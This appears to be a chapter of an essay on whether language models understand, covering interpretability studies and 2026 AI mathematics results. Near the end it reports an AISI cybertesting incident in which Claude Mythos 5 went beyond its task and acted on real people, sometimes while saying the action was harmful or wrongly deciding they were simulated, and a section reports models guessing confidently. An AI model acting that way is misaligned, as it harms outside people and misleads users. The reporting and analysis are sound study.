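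A circuit is a group of parts of a network that carry out a computation together. The induction head is a simple example. Suppose a text mentions "Michael Jordan" and later "Michael" again. One part has marked "Jordan" as the token that followed "Michael", and another part finds the mark and makes "Jordan" a likely continuation. The circuit works equally well on random tokens, so it doesn't depend on having memorized particular names.

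Finding a feature or a circuit doesn't show that the network relies on it. To check, researchers strengthen, erase or replace the feature and see whether the output changes as they predicted. Lindsey and colleagues did this with the features that add 36 and 59.

### The Golden Gate Bridge

The best-known feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues found it when they used a sparse autoencoder to extract millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model (*Scaling Monosemanticity*, 2024). The feature became active when text in any of several languages mentioned the bridge, when a text described the bridge without naming it, and when the model saw a picture of it. Only the bridge produced the feature's strongest activity, so it was not simply a feature for bridges or famous landmarks. Anthropic reports that the closest features included ones for Alcatraz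 Island, the 1906 earthquake and *Vertigo*, a Hitchcock film set in San Francisco.

The researchers then fixed the feature at ten times its usual maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model normally answered that it had none, but now it answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge." Anthropic briefly let the public talk to a version with the feature amplified, which brought up the bridge in conversations about almost anything. In *Golden Gate Claude*, Willison asked it to name a pet pelican, and it first suggested "Golden Gate", citing the bird's striking orange colour and suspension cables.

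So the feature can control what the model says. But at ten times its usual maximum, the feature puts the network in a state it never reaches by itself, so the experiment is weaker evidence of what the feature does in ordinary use. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* adds that when the feature is active, the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge. Researchers had named the feature after the texts that activated it most strongly. The unrelated activity matters less if the rest of the network filters out weak activity, and Beckmann and Queloz think networks can filter out much of it.

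If the feature is accurately named, the model treats many different descriptions as being about one thing, which meets the criterion for conceptual understanding. This is a modest achievement, since a person can recognise the bridge in any photograph without knowing what holds it up.

### An Othello board from lists of moves

A network can store a fact by connecting features, so that activating the feature for the bridge also activates the feature for San Francisco. This connection works for any description that activates the first feature, unlike an entry in a look-up table. But the fact never changes, whereas Beckmann and Queloz's best case for the second tier is a network that tracks a changing situation.

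Othello is a two-player game on a 64-square board. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can change discs all over the board, so knowing who played on a square doesn't tell you whose disc is there now.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves, written as lists such as "E3, D3, C5". They did not give it the rules or show it a board. Training reduced the share of its top predictions that were illegal moves from 93% to 0.01%. To test whether it had memorised games, the researchers trained another copy on data that excluded every game starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. That copy's top predictions were still illegal only 0.02% of the time.

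They then trained probes to predict from the network's activity whether each square was black, white or empty. The best probes were wrong on only 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for probes on an untrained network. But these probes were themselves small neural networks, so they might have been computing the board state themselves instead of reading it from the transformer. Simple probes like the one in the formula above were wrong at least 20% of the time. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely removed this doubt by showing that the network represents discs as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of whoever moves next, rather than as black or white. Simple probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were right up to 99.6% of the time.

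The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in which Li and colleagues changed the network's activity so that the probe read one disc as the other colour. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. Across 1,000 cases, the predictions contained 0.12 errors on average, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The method worked just as well, with 0.06 errors, on boards that no legal game can produce, where the network could not have remembered what usually follows.

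Li compares the network to a crow that sits outside a window, hears two people calling out their Othello moves, and starts calling out legal moves itself. A grid of seeds on its perch matches the board. If someone rearranges the seeds, the crow calls out a move that is legal only in the new arrangement.

The crow is much like Bender and Koller's octopus, which had only messages to go on. The network did better than Bender and Koller would have expected, but the moves of an Othello game completely determine the board, whereas telegrams about coconuts leave out much of what there is to know about them. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) found that seven language models trained on Othello, including Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, also represented the board. This extends the result to more models, but it is still about a small, closed world.

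Even there, the network didn't depend only on its internal representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, it often worked out the legal moves at an earlier layer than the state of the board. With few empty squares left, a simpler rule may be enough to find the legal moves. Yet editing the board representation still changed the network's predictions late in the game, so it seems to use both methods at once.

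### From memorising sums to computing them

Beckmann and Queloz's best example of principled understanding is a small transformer that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained in 2023 to add numbers that wrap round at 113. On a clock, numbers wrap round at 12, so 9 + 5 is 2. In the network's task, 55 + 71 is 13 (126 − 113). There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 such sums, and the network trained on only some of them.

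The model first memorised its training sums, so it soon got all of them right but did badly on others. After about 10,000 passes through the same examples, its accuracy on sums it had never seen rose sharply to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking".

The network had learned to treat numbers as positions on a circle, where n has the angle

360° × n / 113

So 55 is at 175.2° and 71 is at 226.2°. Turning through both angles gives 401.4°, which is a full circle plus 41.4°, and 41.4° is the angle for 13. The wrapping round happens by itself, and the network never has to subtract 113. It stores each position as a sine and a cosine, and combines two angles A and B with rules from school trigonometry:

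cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

It then gives every possible answer c, with angle C, a score of cos(A + B − C). The right answer, 13, scores 1, but 12 and 14 score 0.998, which makes them hard to tell apart from it. The network therefore repeats the calculation on several circles that turn at different speeds. On a circle that turns 20 times as fast, for example, 12 and 14 score only 0.44. An answer of 30 scores 0.998 on the fast circle but only 0.59 on the slow one. When the scores from these two circles are added, 13 gets 2 and no other answer gets more than 1.87. The actual network used five circles, which together pick out the right answer.

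The researchers found grokking only when training penalised large weights, a penalty that favours one compact method over thousands of stored answers. They disabled different parts of the network at different stages of training and found that the circular method had developed gradually while the memorised answers were still in place. Performance on new sums jumped when the penalty removed those answers. A sudden jump in scores can therefore hide a gradual change inside the network, which is a reason not to infer from the jump that understanding is all-or-nothing.

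Beckmann and Queloz think the circuit meets the main conditions that philosophers set for explanatory understanding, because it relies on geometric truths, unifies thousands of facts and gives right answers to new questions. The circuit shows that training to predict the next token can produce more than memorised answers. But a pocket calculator also applies a general method to sums that nobody has entered before, and few people would say it understands them. Unlike the calculator, the network discovered its method, but this matters only if understanding depends on how the method was acquired. The network also does just one kind of sum, and cannot explain why turning round a circle is a way of adding. Beckmann and Queloz call this understanding "crystallised", since it stays fixed after training, and contrast it with the "fluid" ability to find a principle in a new problem, which ARC puzzles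 test.

### Maps of Manhattan

Other networks seem to predict well without learning the structure behind what they predict. One is the taxi network that Keyon Vafa described to the Harvard Gazette. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on routes through Manhattan's 4,580 intersections. Each route gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns. Some networks learned from the shortest routes between two places, and others from random wandering.

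Almost every turn the networks predicted was legal, but this is a weak test because many different intersections allow the same turns. The researchers therefore compared routes that end at the same intersection and have the same destination. The same continuations are legal for both routes, so a network with a sound map should treat them alike. The network trained on random routes passed this test about half the time, and the one trained on shortest routes only 10% of the time. Normally, 99% of the shortest-route network's routes were valid, but only 69% were when random detours replaced 1% of its moves.

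The impossible street map came from the network trained on random routes. To test whether the network had a good map and only made mistakes in using it, Vafa and colleagues added random mistakes to correct routes at the same rate as the network made them. The map they reconstructed from these routes was much closer to Manhattan, so they concluded that the network's own map was incoherent.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the same network and found a very good map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from the network's activity whether the taxi was there with at least 90% accuracy. Given the activity and a turn, they could predict the next intersection 89% of the time. In an experiment much like editing the Othello board, they replaced the feature for the taxi's position with the feature for another intersection near the destination.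 In 93% of 200 tests, the network output the move that led to the destination from the new position.

Most of the network's mistakes came from confusing its current position with another. The features for intersections overlap, and the signal for the current position became weak on long journeys that were still far from their destination. When the researchers strengthened the right signal after every move, the share of journeys without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. These mistakes are concentrated on difficult journeys, unlike the random ones that Vafa and colleagues added, which may be why the two reconstructed maps looked so different.

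So Dr Decode, who judges understanding by internal structure, has more reason to be satisfied with this network than its reconstructed map suggested. Beckmann and colleagues also examined two networks trained on shortest routes, but could reliably identify only 13% and 17% of intersections in them. Both represented the direction of the destination but had a poor map. Vafa and colleagues' conclusion therefore seems right about the networks trained on shortest routes and wrong about the one whose map became famous.

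### Orbits without Newton's law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a transformer that predicts where planets will go has learned about gravity. They trained one on 10 million simulated sequences of positions, and it predicted new orbits almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions. According to Newton, the force F depends on the masses m₁ and m₂ and the distance r:

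F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

For one sample of solar systems, the search instead returned

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁))

which leaves out the distance and one of the masses altogether. Four other samples produced four other formulas, all of them nonsense. A model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law by the same procedure, so the procedure can work.

The network didn't need Newton's law to predict orbits. Kepler predicted them using ellipses, decades before anyone could explain why orbits had that shape. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) found that a network's design affects whether it learns Kepler's approach or Newton's. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens, so their network had to learn which tokens represented nearby positions. It learned this poorly, so it lacked the accurate distances needed to work out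 a force.

Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead of tokens, and added noise during training to make the network more robust. When the network was given 100 earlier positions, probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less accurately. With only two, they recovered the force almost perfectly and the ellipse less accurately. A transformer can therefore represent the force when it has few earlier positions to use. But Liu and colleagues kept the strength of the sun's pull constant, so this network could not have learned how the force depends on mass.

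The Keplerian network also made better long-range predictions, because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to small errors. As with LOOK-UP and EQUATION, the system with the more basic principle scored worse.

### Many mechanisms at once

The small network used one compact method for its circular sums, but Beckmann and Queloz report that large language models do ordinary addition by combining many narrow rules, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with 36 + 59. One such rule determines only whether the sum is odd or even. The Othello network also has rules for small parts of the board, along with neurons that track how far the game has gone and give more weight to edge squares near the end of the game.

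These "rules of thumb" are not equally reliable. Two odd numbers always have an even sum, so a network that combines enough rules like this one can have a sound method, even if an inelegant one. Late moves in Othello are only *usually* at the edge, so a network that relies on this will go wrong in unusual games, however many similar rules it has.

Beckmann and Queloz conclude that a language model is a "motley mix" of mechanisms, some crude and some amounting to understanding, and that many work on the same question in parallel. To complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", Claude 3.5 Haiku used at least two routes. The words "plays" and "sport" made every sport more likely, while the name made basketball more likely and other sports less likely. In another study they describe, researchers removed the weights that mattered for only a few inputs. The model became worse at reciting passages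 and answering questions from memory, but it could still reason logically and answer questions about a text it was given nearly as well as before.

Researchers found a circuit that handles an argument's logical form correctly, but they also found that other mechanisms, which respond to what the sentences are about, can override it. For example, the argument "All apples are vegetations, and all vegetations are institutions, so some apples are institutions" is valid as long as there are apples, but models accept it less readily than a valid argument with sensible premises.

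A yes or no answer to "Does the model understand logic?" would therefore leave something out. The model has a circuit that does what a logician would want, but it still gets some arguments wrong because their premises are implausible. Beckmann and Queloz prefer to ask which mechanisms produce a given answer. Someone who wants a verdict on the whole model could still say it understands logic if the better mechanisms usually determine its answers, but would have to specify how often is enough.

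They also think the mixture makes models harder to trust, because you can't tell from a long run of right answers which mechanisms produced them. People use shortcuts too, but Beckmann and Queloz say people can override them and look for a few principles that explain a lot. That describes a careful scientist better than it describes most people most of the time. For example, the schoolchildren who calculated the captain's age from his sheep and goats didn't override their shortcut.

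### From structure to understanding

An internal state can carry information about something without representing it. The width of a tree's rings carries information about past rainfall, but the tree doesn't represent the weather. Any network that predicts well will have some internal states that vary with whatever produced its data, so finding a state that correlates with the Golden Gate Bridge is not enough to show that the network has a thought about the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz discuss a similar objection about climate models. An expert could detect jet streams in a climate model's calculations even if no part of the model represents a jet stream, and nobody would say that the model understands jet streams.

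There is a good reply for the Othello board. The network uses the board to choose its moves, as the edits show, whereas a tree does nothing with the information in the width of its rings. Training selected the states that represent the board because they help the network predict legal moves. So the states have a function and can be wrong, like the fly detector in a frog's brain.

Other states that researchers can decode may not affect a network's output. In the taxi network, the features for intersections contain enough information to recover latitude and longitude very accurately, but Beckmann and colleagues say they did not show that the network uses this information. Liu and colleagues decoded the force on a planet but reported no test of whether changing it would change the planet's predicted motion. Until someone runs that test, their result shows only that the information is available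 in the network, not that the network computes orbits from forces.

A network may also use a state for one purpose but not for others. When Vafa and colleagues retrained Othello networks on new tasks, the networks tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. A person who understood the position could say who had more discs as easily as which moves were legal.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Goldstein and Levinstein hold that having beliefs and desires requires both internal representations and stable dispositions to act. The main philosophical theories of representation explain it by the information a state carries, its causes, its structure or its function. Goldstein and Levinstein argue, partly from studies like the one on Othello, that language models meet the key conditions of each theory. They find the evidence about dispositions inconclusive.

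The Othello network represents the board in detail, but its training on random games gave it no tendency to try to win. It understands a position if understanding takes only an accurate representation that guides the choice of legal moves. But if understanding requires knowledge, and knowledge requires belief, the network may also need a stable disposition to act on what it represents. A language model whose answer depends on which of its mechanisms prevails may lack such a disposition.

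## What models do in mathematics and real tasks

Researchers have traced complete methods mostly in small networks, such as the one that plays Othello. Tracing a leading model through hours of work is much harder, but anyone can examine its output. In 2026 that output began to include answers to mathematical questions that people had failed to settle for decades. These answers test the sceptic's claim that a model succeeds only on problems that resemble its training examples.

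### Two conjectures that turned out to be false

The Jacobian conjecture concerns functions that take several numbers and return equally many, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian of such a function measures how much it stretches volumes near each point. Where the Jacobian isn't zero, nearby inputs have different outputs, so an output identifies its input if we already know roughly where the input was. According to the conjecture, if the Jacobian is the same non-zero number everywhere, no two inputs share an output, so the output alone identifies the input. This needs proof because inputs that are far apart could share an output even if nearby ones don't. On a spiral ramp, for example, two people standing close together are above different points on the ground, but someone a full turn higher can be above the same point as one of them.

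In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample with three inputs and three outputs. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed it with proof-checking software. They report that the announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the model Claude Fable with work that led to the function:

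F(x, y, z) = ( (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy), y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z )

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the inputs (1, −1.5, 6.5), (−1, 1.5, 6.5) and (0, 0, −0.25) all give the output (−0.25, 0, 0).

Anyone can check this by hand. For the first input, the last number in the output is 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0. Finding the function is much harder, as Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). With polynomials of degree seven, about 1,300 coefficients of the Jacobian must be exactly zero, and three such polynomials have only 360 coefficients to adjust. Tao thinks brute force is highly unlikely to find a function that works.

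Two months earlier, OpenAI (2026) had announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture about distances. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid of a million points has 1,998,000 such pairs, or about two for each point. In better arrangements the number per point keeps growing as n grows, but extremely slowly, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. The model proved that for some fixed ε > 0 there are arbitrarily large sets of points with at least

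n^(1+ε)

pairs, so the number per point can grow as fast as a power of n.

Mathematicians disagreed more about how original this result was than about how important it was. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026) quotes Daniel Litt as calling it the first result an AI had produced autonomously that was exciting in itself. But Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the model used known tools, though apparently nobody had applied them to this problem before. Several experts added that proving Erdős right would have been mathematically richer, because such proofs usually need new insights that are useful elsewhere.

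### Why the answers can't have been stored

LOOK-UP, the table of falling times, can return only what somebody has entered. Nobody had written down a counterexample to either conjecture, so the models can't have retrieved one. They could have retrieved the ingredients, as human mathematicians do, but they still had to recognise which ones would help.

Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collects responses to the results that OpenAI released in October on 372 open problems. In one response, Roman Sauer discusses a favourite trick, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. Sauer had already used the trick in a published paper, but its relevance to two of the problems OpenAI solved with it was apparently not in the literature. Sauer thinks those two problems "could not be farther apart". On Strevens's view, grasping something is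 being able to recognise new instances of it, so this is some evidence that the model grasped what the trick is for.

A sceptic might reply that the models tried a huge number of possibilities until something worked. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, estimate very roughly that each of OpenAI's October results took between 1 and 20 million tokens. If a proof is 10,000 tokens long, 20 million tokens are enough for 2,000 complete attempts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are

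(10⁵)^10,000 = 10^50,000

strings of that length, nearly all of them nonsense. A model that succeeds within 2,000 attempts must be very good at choosing what to try.

Most of AI's recent results on open problems have been general proofs, which have to cover infinitely many cases at once. This counts against the suspicion that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, where one lucky hit settles the question. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found a similar share, 21%, in OpenAI's October release. The general proofs include one of the Riemann hypothesis, which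 Alpöge completed in November with unreleased Claude models.

### Proving something and seeing why it is true

The announced function shows *that* the Jacobian conjecture is false without showing why. Mathematicians found an explanation afterwards, and Tao's version of it starts from multiplication. Multiply a linear expression L by a quadratic expression Q, and the result is a cubic. The cubic alone doesn't reveal which of its factors was L. For example,

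s²t − t³/4 = t × (s − t/2) × (s + t/2)

so L could have been any of three things. But someone who knows roughly what L and Q were can recover them exactly from the product, provided that L isn't also a factor of Q and that there is a rule for dividing constants between the two. Multiplication is then like the spiral ramp, since one can undo it locally but not globally. In the coordinates of the counterexample, this cubic is the output (−0.25, 0, 0), and the three inputs that lead to it are the three choices of L.

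That explains most of the mystery. But the argument also needs the permitted pairs of L and Q to match ordinary three-dimensional space exactly. There are essentially three ways to restrict the cubics, and only one of them gives this match. Tao can verify this by calculation but has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for it. He is as certain as anyone can be that the conjecture is false, but only partly understands why. Even an outstanding mathematician can therefore have a correct proof without fully understanding why the theorem holds.

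Proof-checking software confirms each step of a proof without understanding any of it. Claude Fable did more, because it helped find the function. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, complain that the AI gave no explanation. They show that simple properties explain which terms appear in the function, but not its coefficients. The missing explanation doesn't prove that the model had no idea why the function works. Like the mechanic, it may have understood more than it put into words, and a short announcement leaves out most of the work behind it. Leech and colleagues note that only ten of OpenAI's October results came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts.

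One could instead ask a model a what-if question, such as whether the construction would still work with one of the other two restrictions on the cubics. A model that understood why the construction works should be able to answer. The question would have been a better test on the day of the discovery, because Tao's post now gives the answer and a model trained on the post could repeat it.

It is also unclear which system would have had the understanding. In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026), a blog post from the same week, John D. Cook describes asking Claude what mathematicians had believed before the counterexample. Claude replied that nobody had found one and that the problem was still open. A person who had found the counterexample would have remembered it, but a model's weights don't change when it makes a discovery, so anything Claude Fable understood about the function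 belonged to one session of work, or to that session together with Alpöge.

### Human understanding and the model's own

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that language models can solve major problems, but hold that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding, and that AI companies are damaging mathematics by treating it as a benchmark. When people solved a famous problem, new ideas reliably came with the solution, and other mathematicians spent years discussing and simplifying them until students could learn them. If AI produces too many answers too quickly, mathematicians could have no time for this work.

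The medallists are concerned with what people understand, so their argument doesn't depend on whether the models understand the proofs. A proof that only a machine understands adds nothing to human understanding. Mathematicians can learn from a proof even if the model that produced it understood nothing, as in Tao's account of the counterexample.

Their argument does bear indirectly on the models. If solving a famous problem was a good sign of insight because of how people solve problems, it may not be a good sign in a system that works differently. The same worry applies to GPT-4 and the bar exam, but it has less force here because an open problem has no known answer that a model could have seen. Still, a system with an enormous memory and no fatigue could solve a problem that people couldn't, without having deeper insight than they had. Jacob Tsimerman, quoted in Scientific American, points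 to this advantage when he says that AIs can "play for longer and in more treacherous waters".

In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied to the medallists. He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argues that what counts as understanding changes. Human mathematicians completed the classification of finite simple groups, but it fills thousands of pages, more than any one of them can fully absorb. If the mathematical community understands it anyway, then understanding can belong to a community, and perhaps to one that includes machines.

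In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas in OpenAI's 372 sets of results could use them for all sorts of new things. Aaronson sees this as a reason to keep human understanding central, unless people are happy to leave understanding and applying the ideas to AI as well. The same point suggests testing the models' own understanding by whether they can apply an idea from one of their proofs to a problem that nobody has connected with it. A model that can do this has the ability that makes the idea worth understanding.

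### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

The leading models differ greatly in how well they recognize when they don't know something, though one might expect this ability in a system that can prove theorems. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions on many topics and measures how often they guess when they don't know the correct answer. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. In October the firm had reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, also at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Artificial Analysis (2026) had corrected ambiguous and erroneous questions in the test that month, so bad questions are a less likely explanation of the high rates.

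GPT-6.2 Astra isn't ignorant. It answered more questions correctly than any other model except Claude Fable 5.2. A made-up example shows how this can go with a high rate of guessing:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Share of given answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows more, guesses on 59% of the rest | 60 | 24 | 16 | 71% |
| Knows less, guesses on 4% of the rest | 50 | 2 | 48 | 96% |

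A user who can check the answers might prefer the first model, while one who can't would be safer with the second.

Guessing is weak evidence about how well a model understands a subject. Students also guess when a wrong answer is marked no lower than a blank, and training can reward guessing in the same way. But if a model states its guesses as confidently as what it knows, a doctor who asks it about a puzzling diagnosis can't tell from its tone whether the answer is a guess.

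### Calling an action harmful and doing it anyway

A more troubling gap appeared in a cybersecurity test run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that in 9 of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the task and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute says no harm resulted.

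Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often took the same kind of action even when it said, if asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. It also often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people involved were part of the simulation. This conclusion was true by luck in the recreated tests, but the same kind of reasoning had led to a false conclusion in the original test. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, though Mythos 5 showed the problem most clearly.

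People also do things they know to be harmful. A smoker may understand the risks of smoking, so the gap between the model's answers and its actions doesn't prove that it fails to understand harm. The model could classify the actions correctly when asked, but it often didn't use that classification when choosing how to act. Baumberger holds that understanding requires a policy of use, and the model's policy seems to have covered its answers about harm better than its actions.

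Tests of whether models respond to relevant features give similar evidence. How one treats a person should depend greatly on whether they are real and have no part in a test. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that telling the model that the person was real and unconnected with the test didn't reduce how often it acted this way. The model may have given this fact no weight. Or it may not have believed what it was told, since a simulation might include such a statement, in which case its mistake was about its situation rather than about what matters.

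### What observation alone can show

A single success refutes the claim that no language model could do something. The two disproofs therefore refute, without a controlled experiment, the claim that models can only repeat answers people have already found. Real use also exposes models to conditions that nobody thought to test, which is what revealed the problem with Mythos 5.

It is much harder to learn how often something happens from such cases. OpenAI's model produced results on 372 problems out of about 4,000, or roughly 9%. That isn't a poor score, since people had solved none of them, but someone who saw only the published papers would not know about the other 91%. Complaints have the opposite bias. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what its user wanted,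 and that most of the feedback is negative. Annoyed users may be more likely to write about their experience, and nobody knows how a different model would have handled their requests.

Observing what a model does also doesn't establish why it does it. The July incident showed that Mythos 5 could act against people outside a test, but researchers had to recreate the incident, changing what the model knew and asking it separate questions, to show that believing an action was harmful wasn't enough to stop the model. They could run a similar experiment in mathematics by taking a theorem that a model has proved, removing a condition that the proof needs, and asking the model to prove the resulting false statement. A model that understood the original proof should be able to say which step no longer works.
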